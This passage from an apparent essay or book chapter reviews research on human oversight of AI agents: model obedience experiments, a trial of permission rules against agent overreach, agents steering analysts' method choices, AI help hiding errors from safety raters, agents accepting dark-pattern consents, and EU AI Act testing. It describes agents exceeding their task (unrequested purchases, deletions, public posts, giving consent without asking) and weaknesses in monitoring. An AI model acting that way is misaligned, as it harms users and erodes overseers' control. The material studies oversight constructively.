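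Forecasts also make a result easier to judge. The people Milgram polled did not expect most of his participants to go to the end, though that result can seem obvious to anyone who already knows it. Before the clerk's study starts, the researchers could ask accounts managers how many people in each of the four groups will skip the comparison. The managers should make their forecasts for the average clerk, because in Amsterdam people's forecasts for the average person, though still far too low, were closer than their forecasts for themselves.

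### Language models as pilot participants

Bocchiaro and colleagues ran eight pilots with 92 students before their procedure was ready. If researchers could replace some of those students with a language model, they would save a lot of time and money.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) used the models of the time to simulate participants in experiments. They gave a model the beginning of a written record, for example of Ms. Wagner sitting at Milgram's shock generator, and had it write what she did next. They simulated many participants by changing the surname and title. The largest model produced results broadly like Milgram's. Its training data probably included descriptions of Milgram's experiment, so they also wrote a new obedience scenario. They suggest that such simulations could help researchers design costly studies with people.

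Aher and colleagues also asked simulated people to estimate obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium. With the newer models, most of the simulated people gave perfect answers. The researchers call this hyper-accuracy distortion and suspect that it comes from training models to be truthful. A simulated clerk with the same flaw might spot every swapped digit in an account number, so she couldn't be used to estimate how often people open the order and still miss the error.

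More recent tests use the model itself as the participant. Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, had 11 open models play the teacher, with 12 shock buttons and up to five prods. They ran each model 30 times under each of eight conditions. In the condition closest to Milgram's procedure, one model pressed the last button in 28 of the 30 runs, two others did so in 20 and 15 runs, two did so once each, and the remaining six never did. A researcher who used one of these models as a pilot participant could conclude that nearly everyone obeys or that nobody does, depending on the model.

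Technical details mattered almost as much. In that same condition, DeepSeek-V3 never reached the last button, but it did in 18 of 30 runs when the program deleted the model's earlier comments from the conversation and kept only its choices, with nothing else changed. The program also rejected any answer in the wrong format and asked again. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think many of the rejected answers were refusals, some of which turned into compliance on the second try, though they haven't confirmed this. Two models gave badly formatted answers nearly 40% of the time in the condition closest to Milgram's. The clerk's script avoids this problem by giving a neutral reply to anything unforeseen instead of repeating the request.

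Many of those models are small or old. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in an office job much like the clerk's. Each model played an auditor and estimated how much a company should set aside for unpaid bills or other losses. Then the partner in charge, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm or the client's finance chief called the estimate too high or too low, without giving any evidence, and asked the model to reconsider. Under auditing standards, the client's unsupported opinion shouldn't change the estimate.

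Wang tested eight models, some at more than one reasoning setting, for twelve versions in all. The partner's objection significantly shifted the average estimate in nine versions, and the colleague's and outside reviewer's objections each did so in seven. When the finance chief pushed for the client's own figure, the GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet never moved towards it. Hinting at a promotion or a job made the models revise less, and they described the hint as a threat to their independence.

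Human auditors have behaved differently. In the classic experiment that Wang cites, pressure from a superior made auditors more willing to approve a false balance, but pressure from peers had no significant effect. In other studies, auditors gave way to clients up to a point. Wang didn't test people on the same task, so some of the contrast may come from differences between the experiments. The models also differed from each other. The colleague never changed Astra's estimate but shifted that of Google's Gemma 4 by a quarter to a third of the gap between the client's figure and the audit team's.

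Neither of these tests asked a model to predict what people would do. A model that refuses to give shocks might still correctly predict that most people would give them, as a psychologist who knows the literature could. The tests show only that a model's own behaviour is a poor substitute for a person's. We would expect the same with skip requests, because the clerk skips the comparison partly to save herself a minute and because refusing Maria is awkward. A model doesn't need to save time for itself or face Maria at work afterwards.

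Running a model more times doesn't show what people would do. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* covers 20 models and about ten million clinical decisions, made under pressures such as authority and urgency, with or without a reminder to verify. That is a good way to study the models, but a thousand runs of one model can't replace a sample of a thousand clerks. More runs would narrow the margin of error around a rate that is wrong for people, which would make the rate more misleading.

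Models are better suited to testing the simulation itself. Researchers could run several models through the invoice task overnight, tell some of them to argue with Maria or ask odd questions, and see where the script fails. They might discover that the "Flag" button stops working after a refusal, or that nobody wrote a reply to "Can you send me the order yourself?" The first pilot, with ten people, could then focus on things models can't show, such as whether the check is tedious enough to tempt anyone to skip it.

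## Trials in which people supervise AI agents

The engineering students in the spacecraft simulation ordered the repairs themselves after getting a machine's advice. When people supervise an AI agent, the agent books the taxi, edits the file or runs the analysis, and they approve or refuse its actions, so checking may be the only part of the job they have left.

### A day of requests from an assistant

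Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a scripted assistant through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and tidying up in the evening. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking the ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's stated goals. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those goals: phoning the airport about the flight, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading recent bank transactions and private messages, and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

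Each request described the action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved, and didn't recommend approval. To check a request, participants had to compare the action with the day's goals, which takes a few seconds. Nobody asked them to skip this check.

One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a language model had reviewed the actions, let eight through and passed the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. The third group wrote their own rules before the day began. They chose whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask, or could never act for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

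| Permission design | People | Average number of prompts | Overreach blocked | Overreach prompts approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18 | 60% | 96 of 238 (40%) |
| Review by a model first | 44 | 10 | 54% | 142 of 308 (46%) |
| Self-written rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 133 of 199 (67%) |

The rule writers blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action (95% interval 8 to 32). They also blocked about 14 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was no longer significant after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. Nearly all necessary actions went through in every group.

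### Why self-written rules protected people less

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent the decision back to them during the day. Of the 245 overreach actions the group faced, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and the remaining 199 prompted participants for a decision.

The rules therefore did a little more good than harm. If the rule writers had approved 40% of their prompts, as the group that reviewed every action did, about 95 of the 245 actions (39%) would have gone ahead, almost the same share as in the other group. The whole gap between the groups comes from how people answered the assistant's prompts.

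The 67% approval rate partly reflects who saw the prompts. People who had banned the assistant from reading private information never saw those requests, so those who did see them were more permissive. But this explains only a little. Counting everyone, 60% of the overreach actions went ahead in the rules group, compared with 40% in the group that approved each action. The airport call doesn't explain the gap either. Almost everyone allowed it, perhaps because it seemed sensible, but without it the approval rates are still 61% in the rules group and 32% in the other.

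It's harder to say why the rule writers approved prompts so readily. They had fewer prompts than the group that approved every action, but the group whose prompts were filtered by the model had fewer still and approved only 46% of the overreach. The mix of prompts doesn't explain it either. Overreach made up about half of the prompts for the rule writers, compared with 39% for the group that approved every action and 70% for the model group.

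Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger. Similarly, some of Caspar's participants said that a block of free choices had made it easier to go along with orders later. The rules may also have changed what people considered when approving a purchase. Someone who has chosen "ask" for spending has accepted that the assistant may sometimes spend money, so she may consider whether $12 is a fair price for insurance and forget that nobody wanted insurance. Yan's data can't distinguish between these explanations, because participants didn't give reasons for their approvals.

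Uneven dropout may also have contributed to the gap. The program assigned the first participants at random, but of the 94 whose data Yan could use, only 16 had written rules, compared with 34 and 44 in the other groups. If the three designs were equally likely, chance would produce a split this uneven about once in 600 times. Some people may have quit when they had to write rules, and if the cautious ones were more likely to quit, the rest would look too permissive. Yan then recruited more people for the rules group alone, but they didn't create the gap, which was already 25 points among the first 94.

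Approving overreach isn't always a mistake, since a traveller may be glad of insurance she never asked for. Yan therefore distinguished what the task required from what the participant wanted, and asked participants about similar actions before the day began. Where people approved every action, outcomes agreed with these earlier answers about 75% of the time. The 40% and 67% are rates at which people let an assistant exceed its instructions, and they include an unknown share of cases where people welcomed the result.

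People in all three groups reported a high degree of control, and the rule writers felt no less in control than the others. Yet they let through an average of 4.2 of the seven overreach actions, compared with 2.8 for people who were asked to approve each action. The rules didn't reliably save time either. The rule writers spent 129 seconds on their decisions, including the time to write the rules, while people who were asked about all 18 actions spent 142 seconds, or about eight seconds per action.

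Choosing "never" for private information would have blocked both overreach actions without blocking any of the day's required work, none of which involved private information. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it. They couldn't know in advance that they wouldn't need to allow such actions, and a general ban might have stopped something useful. Yan suggests that software could show people examples of what a rule would send back to them and, after a few decisions, offer narrower rules, such as letting the assistant write to one person without asking.

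Even a "never" rule would let some tools through in a real product. The study used fixed categories that a researcher had checked, but Yan also built a working version in which a language model assigns each tool to a category. In a test on 120 tools, a "never" rule would have failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered.

The trial measured compliance with an agent's requests. No human assistant made the same requests, so the trial can't show whether people trusted the agent's judgement about insurance or found it easier to say yes.

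### Measuring deference when no answer is wrong

Experts often make decisions that can't be checked against a known correct answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 professional analysts who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative.

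In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), the analysts had to recommend whether to extend the programme and made four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. They could measure success by crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare the farms' results after adjusting for their starting levels, or compare how much each group had changed. They could include all member farms or only those in the programme, and they could weight the data in either of two ways.

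For each decision, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had to make the best honest case for its option without distorting the data, and to concede if the evidence contradicted it.

The coin flip lets researchers measure the agent's influence on decisions that have no right answer. Suppose 80% of analysts would choose yield per hectare if left alone. If the agent has no influence, 80% of them will agree with it when the coin makes it favour yield per hectare, and 20% will agree when the coin makes it favour the other measure. The average agreement should therefore be 50%, and this holds whatever the analysts' own preferences are.

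The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of decisions, ranging from 81% for which farms to cover to 92% for how to measure success. If no analyst deliberately chose the opposite of what the agent favoured, about 72% of the decisions followed the coin. The other 28% would have been the same whichever way it fell, and half of those matched the agent by chance (0.72 + 0.28/2 = 0.86). Fifty people is a small sample, but even if each analyst's four decisions counted as one, a true agreement rate much below 75% would be hard to reconcile with the data.

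Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent made its case. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, they switched 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. This suggests that the agent influenced even analysts who already had an opinion, and not only those without one, for whom accepting its choice would be sensible if both options were good.

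The agent had a smaller direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it didn't. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that this effect just missed significance in the main analysis (p = 0.069 in a one-sided test). By that point the analysts had a productivity estimate to compare with the minimum increase the cooperative required for an extension. That estimate, however, depended on the four earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly chosen preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An overseer who reviews only the final recommendation would miss most of the agent's influence.

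Afterwards, analysts recalled most of their decisions correctly. When asked to justify them, 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half (52%) considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Because so few mentioned the agent, nobody reading the justifications could have told how much it had decided. The omission isn't necessarily dishonest, since people who are asked why they chose a method normally give the reason and leave out where they heard it.

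Herdağdelen and colleagues call this deferral, but it is less certain that the analysts were taking the agent's word. The agent gave arguments, and an analyst who weighs an argument and finds it good has used her own judgement. TecnoAndroid points out that following sound reasoning doesn't by itself mean giving up one's independence. The trial can't separate analysts who were convinced from those who just went along, and its abstract leaves both possibilities open. A second trial could show half of the analysts the same arguments in an unsigned note, or have the agent name an option without arguing for it. If analysts followed the agent nearly as often when it gave no arguments, they would be taking its word.

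Hearing only one side may influence people as much as who presents it. Anthropic's researchers made the agents' preferences stronger than usual so they could measure the effect, and an agent that set out both options might have had far less influence. The trial also had no human colleague arguing for a randomly chosen option, and a confident co-author might well have persuaded just as many analysts.

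Working with the agent also seems to have had benefits. The 50 analysts who used it took a median of 65 minutes, and three of them made serious methodological errors. Another 11 who worked without an agent took a median of 90 minutes, and six of them made such errors. But those 11 had chosen to work alone and had less experience on average, so Mediafax rightly warns against attributing the difference to the agent.

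### AI help and the errors it hides

When questions have right answers, researchers can test whether help from an AI makes people better at catching its mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions. Sampura Research led the project, with contributors from Stanford, the UK AI Security Institute and several other institutions. Raters judged, for example, whether an agent's plan was unsafe, whether a model was being deceptive, and whether a factual answer was right. The most common answer among three raters counted as the human verdict.

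Without help, the raters were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. They tended to fail on different questions, so someone who always picked the right answer when either gave it would have scored 78%.

Shi and colleagues then tried two ways of helping raters. In one, Sonnet gave up to three possible answers, each with a short reason, and the rater chose. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

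| | Raters alone | With help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% right | 20.6% right |
| Questions that Gemini got wrong | 36.2% right | 21.8% right |

On the questions that the models got right, the raters improved by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 with Gemini's. For Sonnet, this gain almost offset the loss on the questions it got wrong. Sonnet got about 35% of the questions wrong, and the raters' 16-point drop on those lowered their overall score by 5.6 points. Their 7.3-point gain on the other 65% raised it by 4.8. The overall score therefore fell by less than a point, to 61.7%, so the help would have appeared to make no difference if only overall accuracy had been reported.

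Safety depends on how often raters miss an agent's unsafe plans. Unaided raters missed 10.3% of them, while raters with Sonnet's suggestions missed 18.8% and raters with the other kind of help missed 15.1%. Raters with help also recognised safe plans more often, so the help seems to have made them readier to judge a plan safe.

Raters' choices from Sonnet's list of answers suggest that this wasn't simply obedience to the machine. The list came in random order and didn't show which answer Sonnet preferred. Even so, when Sonnet's favourite was wrong and another answer on the list was right, raters picked the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about lying models and 16% on a set about emotional conversations, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among three answers. Since they couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, they more likely chose the wrong answer because it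 came with the most convincing reason or was wrong in a way that people also find plausible. The problem with Gemini's method was that, on questions about different cultures, it had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so raters had little left to do except agree.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than the random assignment in the farming trial. Shi and colleagues describe them as observational, so the raters who had help may have differed from those who didn't. The raters were also answering questions rather than inspecting a particular AI answer. Questions were classed as "wrong" using model answers from separate runs, so a rater may have seen different advice. The fall from 36.7% to 20.6% therefore does not exactly measure a fall in how many errors people detect, though it is in the same direction as the results of experiments in which a wrong chatbot answer replaced people's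 own right ones.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a defect that wasn't visible on the screen. Participants often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some made generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. A record of whether people checked would therefore include many who missed the defect.

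AI help can also improve people's work. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that sorts suspicious emails reported by staff and explains its verdicts. Security analysts who had the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute, and the accuracy of their verdicts improved by 77%. Bono works for Microsoft, but the trial was randomised and the gains are large. They are compatible with the results with Sonnet and Gemini, because an agent that is usually right can raise overall accuracy while its users catch fewer of its mistakes. Checking whether that happened here would require separate results for the emails that the agent got wrong.

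### Watching an agent on a deceptive website

Sometimes the danger comes from a third party, such as a website designed to get visitors to agree to things they don't want. Designers call these tricks dark patterns, and one example is a box for personalised advertising that is already ticked. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, exposed AI agents that operate websites to 16 dark patterns. In one case, an agent subscribing to a content creator treated consent to personalised advertising as necessary for the task and gave it without asking the user first.

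Tang and colleagues first tested six agents and chose the one that did best. They then compared that agent working alone, people working alone, and people who watched the agent and could interrupt it, take over and hand control back. People on their own fell for tricks through habit and mental shortcuts. The agents often didn't recognise a trick, and even when their written reasoning mentioned it, they tended to put finishing the task first.

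A human supervisor helped the agent avoid more of the tricks, but some still worked. Supervisors' attention narrowed, and watching was mentally tiring. Supervising differs from answering Yan's prompts because the agent doesn't stop and wait for an answer. The supervisor has to notice the ticked box while the agent is already moving to the next page. If she follows the agent's clicks, she may never look at the box, because it is already ticked and the agent doesn't need to click it.

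The agents in the first phase ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far behind the best models. Newer agents probably fall for fewer of these tricks, but supervising them could be harder because the supervisor would have to stay alert for rarer failures.

### Approval rates from tools in use

Companies that sell coding agents have far more data on approvals than any laboratory. Anthropic reported in a 2026 engineering post on Claude Code's auto mode that users approve 93% of permission prompts. That figure doesn't show whether users read the prompts before approving them.

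An approval rate mixes two quite different rates:

approval rate = share of bad requests × how often people approve bad ones + share of good requests × how often people approve good ones

When users approve 930 of 1,000 prompts, their oversight could be perfect or useless. It is perfect if they refuse exactly the 70 requests that deserve refusal, and useless if they refuse 70 harmless requests and approve all the bad ones. If 200 requests deserve refusal, at least 130 bad ones get through even if every refusal is correct.

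Yan's participants make the same point with real behaviour. Those who approved every action let through 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the overreach. Since seven of the 18 actions were overreach, their overall approval rate was 73%. If the same people had supervised an assistant that overreached once in 100 actions, and had behaved in the same way, their approval rate would have been 0.99 × 94% + 0.01 × 40%, or about 94%. So a rate like Claude Code's is just what one would expect from people who refuse 60% of the requests that go too far. It is also what one would expect from people who never read a prompt and occasionally press the wrong button. (In practice, people would probably become less careful if overreach were that rare.)

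Users are also asked to approve only some of an agent's actions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an analysis of millions of interactions in which experienced users let the agent work for long periods without approving each step, but interrupted it more often during complex tasks. An approval rate excludes both the actions that ran without a prompt and the interruptions, though much of the oversight may happen through interruptions.

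Anthropic has also published figures on who makes the decisions in coding sessions, as classified by a model. People make about 70% of the decisions about what to do and which approach to take, but only about 20% of those about how to carry it out, such as which files to change or commands to run. These figures aren't approval rates either, and the agent may have first suggested a decision that the classifier credits to the user. In the farming trial, the analysts made every decision about method, at least formally.

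A company could learn much more by planting requests that it knows to be bad. The agent would occasionally ask to do something outside its task, the software would block the action even if the user approved it, and the company would count how many users refused. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures. Users would have to know about the tests and agree to them, and too many false alarms could make them ignore real ones.

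### Testing oversight under the EU AI Act

Regulators may soon need such measurements. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also names automation bias as something they should remain aware of. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Skitka's results for pairs suggest that a second person helps little if she has other work to do.

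The Act doesn't specify what share of a system's errors an overseer has to catch. A company could satisfy much of the wording with a stop button and a warning about automation bias. However, Skitka's crews who had such a warning still followed 43% of the wrong directives.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, proposed a stricter approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show evidence that people can provide the oversight the policy relies on. Article 14 doesn't require this, but Article 9 of the same Act requires companies to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds they set in advance. A company could include the human overseer in that test.

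A company with a tool that ranks job applicants, like the dashboard in the study by Kupfer and colleagues, could plant wrong recommendations in a realistic set and give the set to working recruiters. It would count how many wrong recommendations they corrected and how many good ones they overturned. A second group of recruiters should judge the same applicants without the tool. If they get more of the planted cases right than the recruiters who have it, as Shi's unaided raters did, the tool is weakening the oversight meant to catch its errors. Where two applicants are equally good, the company could flip a coin to decide which one the tool favours, as in the farming trial, and see how often recruiters follow it. This last test should be run in a simulation so that it doesn't affect real applicants' chances of getting a job.

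The test has to be fairly large. If recruiters correct 60 of 100 planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, even if each error went to a different recruiter. The company has a reason to set a low threshold, so it would be better for a regulator or a standards body to set it. Because people are more alert when they expect a test, a pass would show what recruiters can do with the tool rather than what they usually do.

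Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring and policing. The clerk's Invoice Assistant and most coding agents probably wouldn't qualify. The article was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Under this schedule, companies that sell hiring tools have about a year left to find out whether recruiters catch the tools' mistakes.
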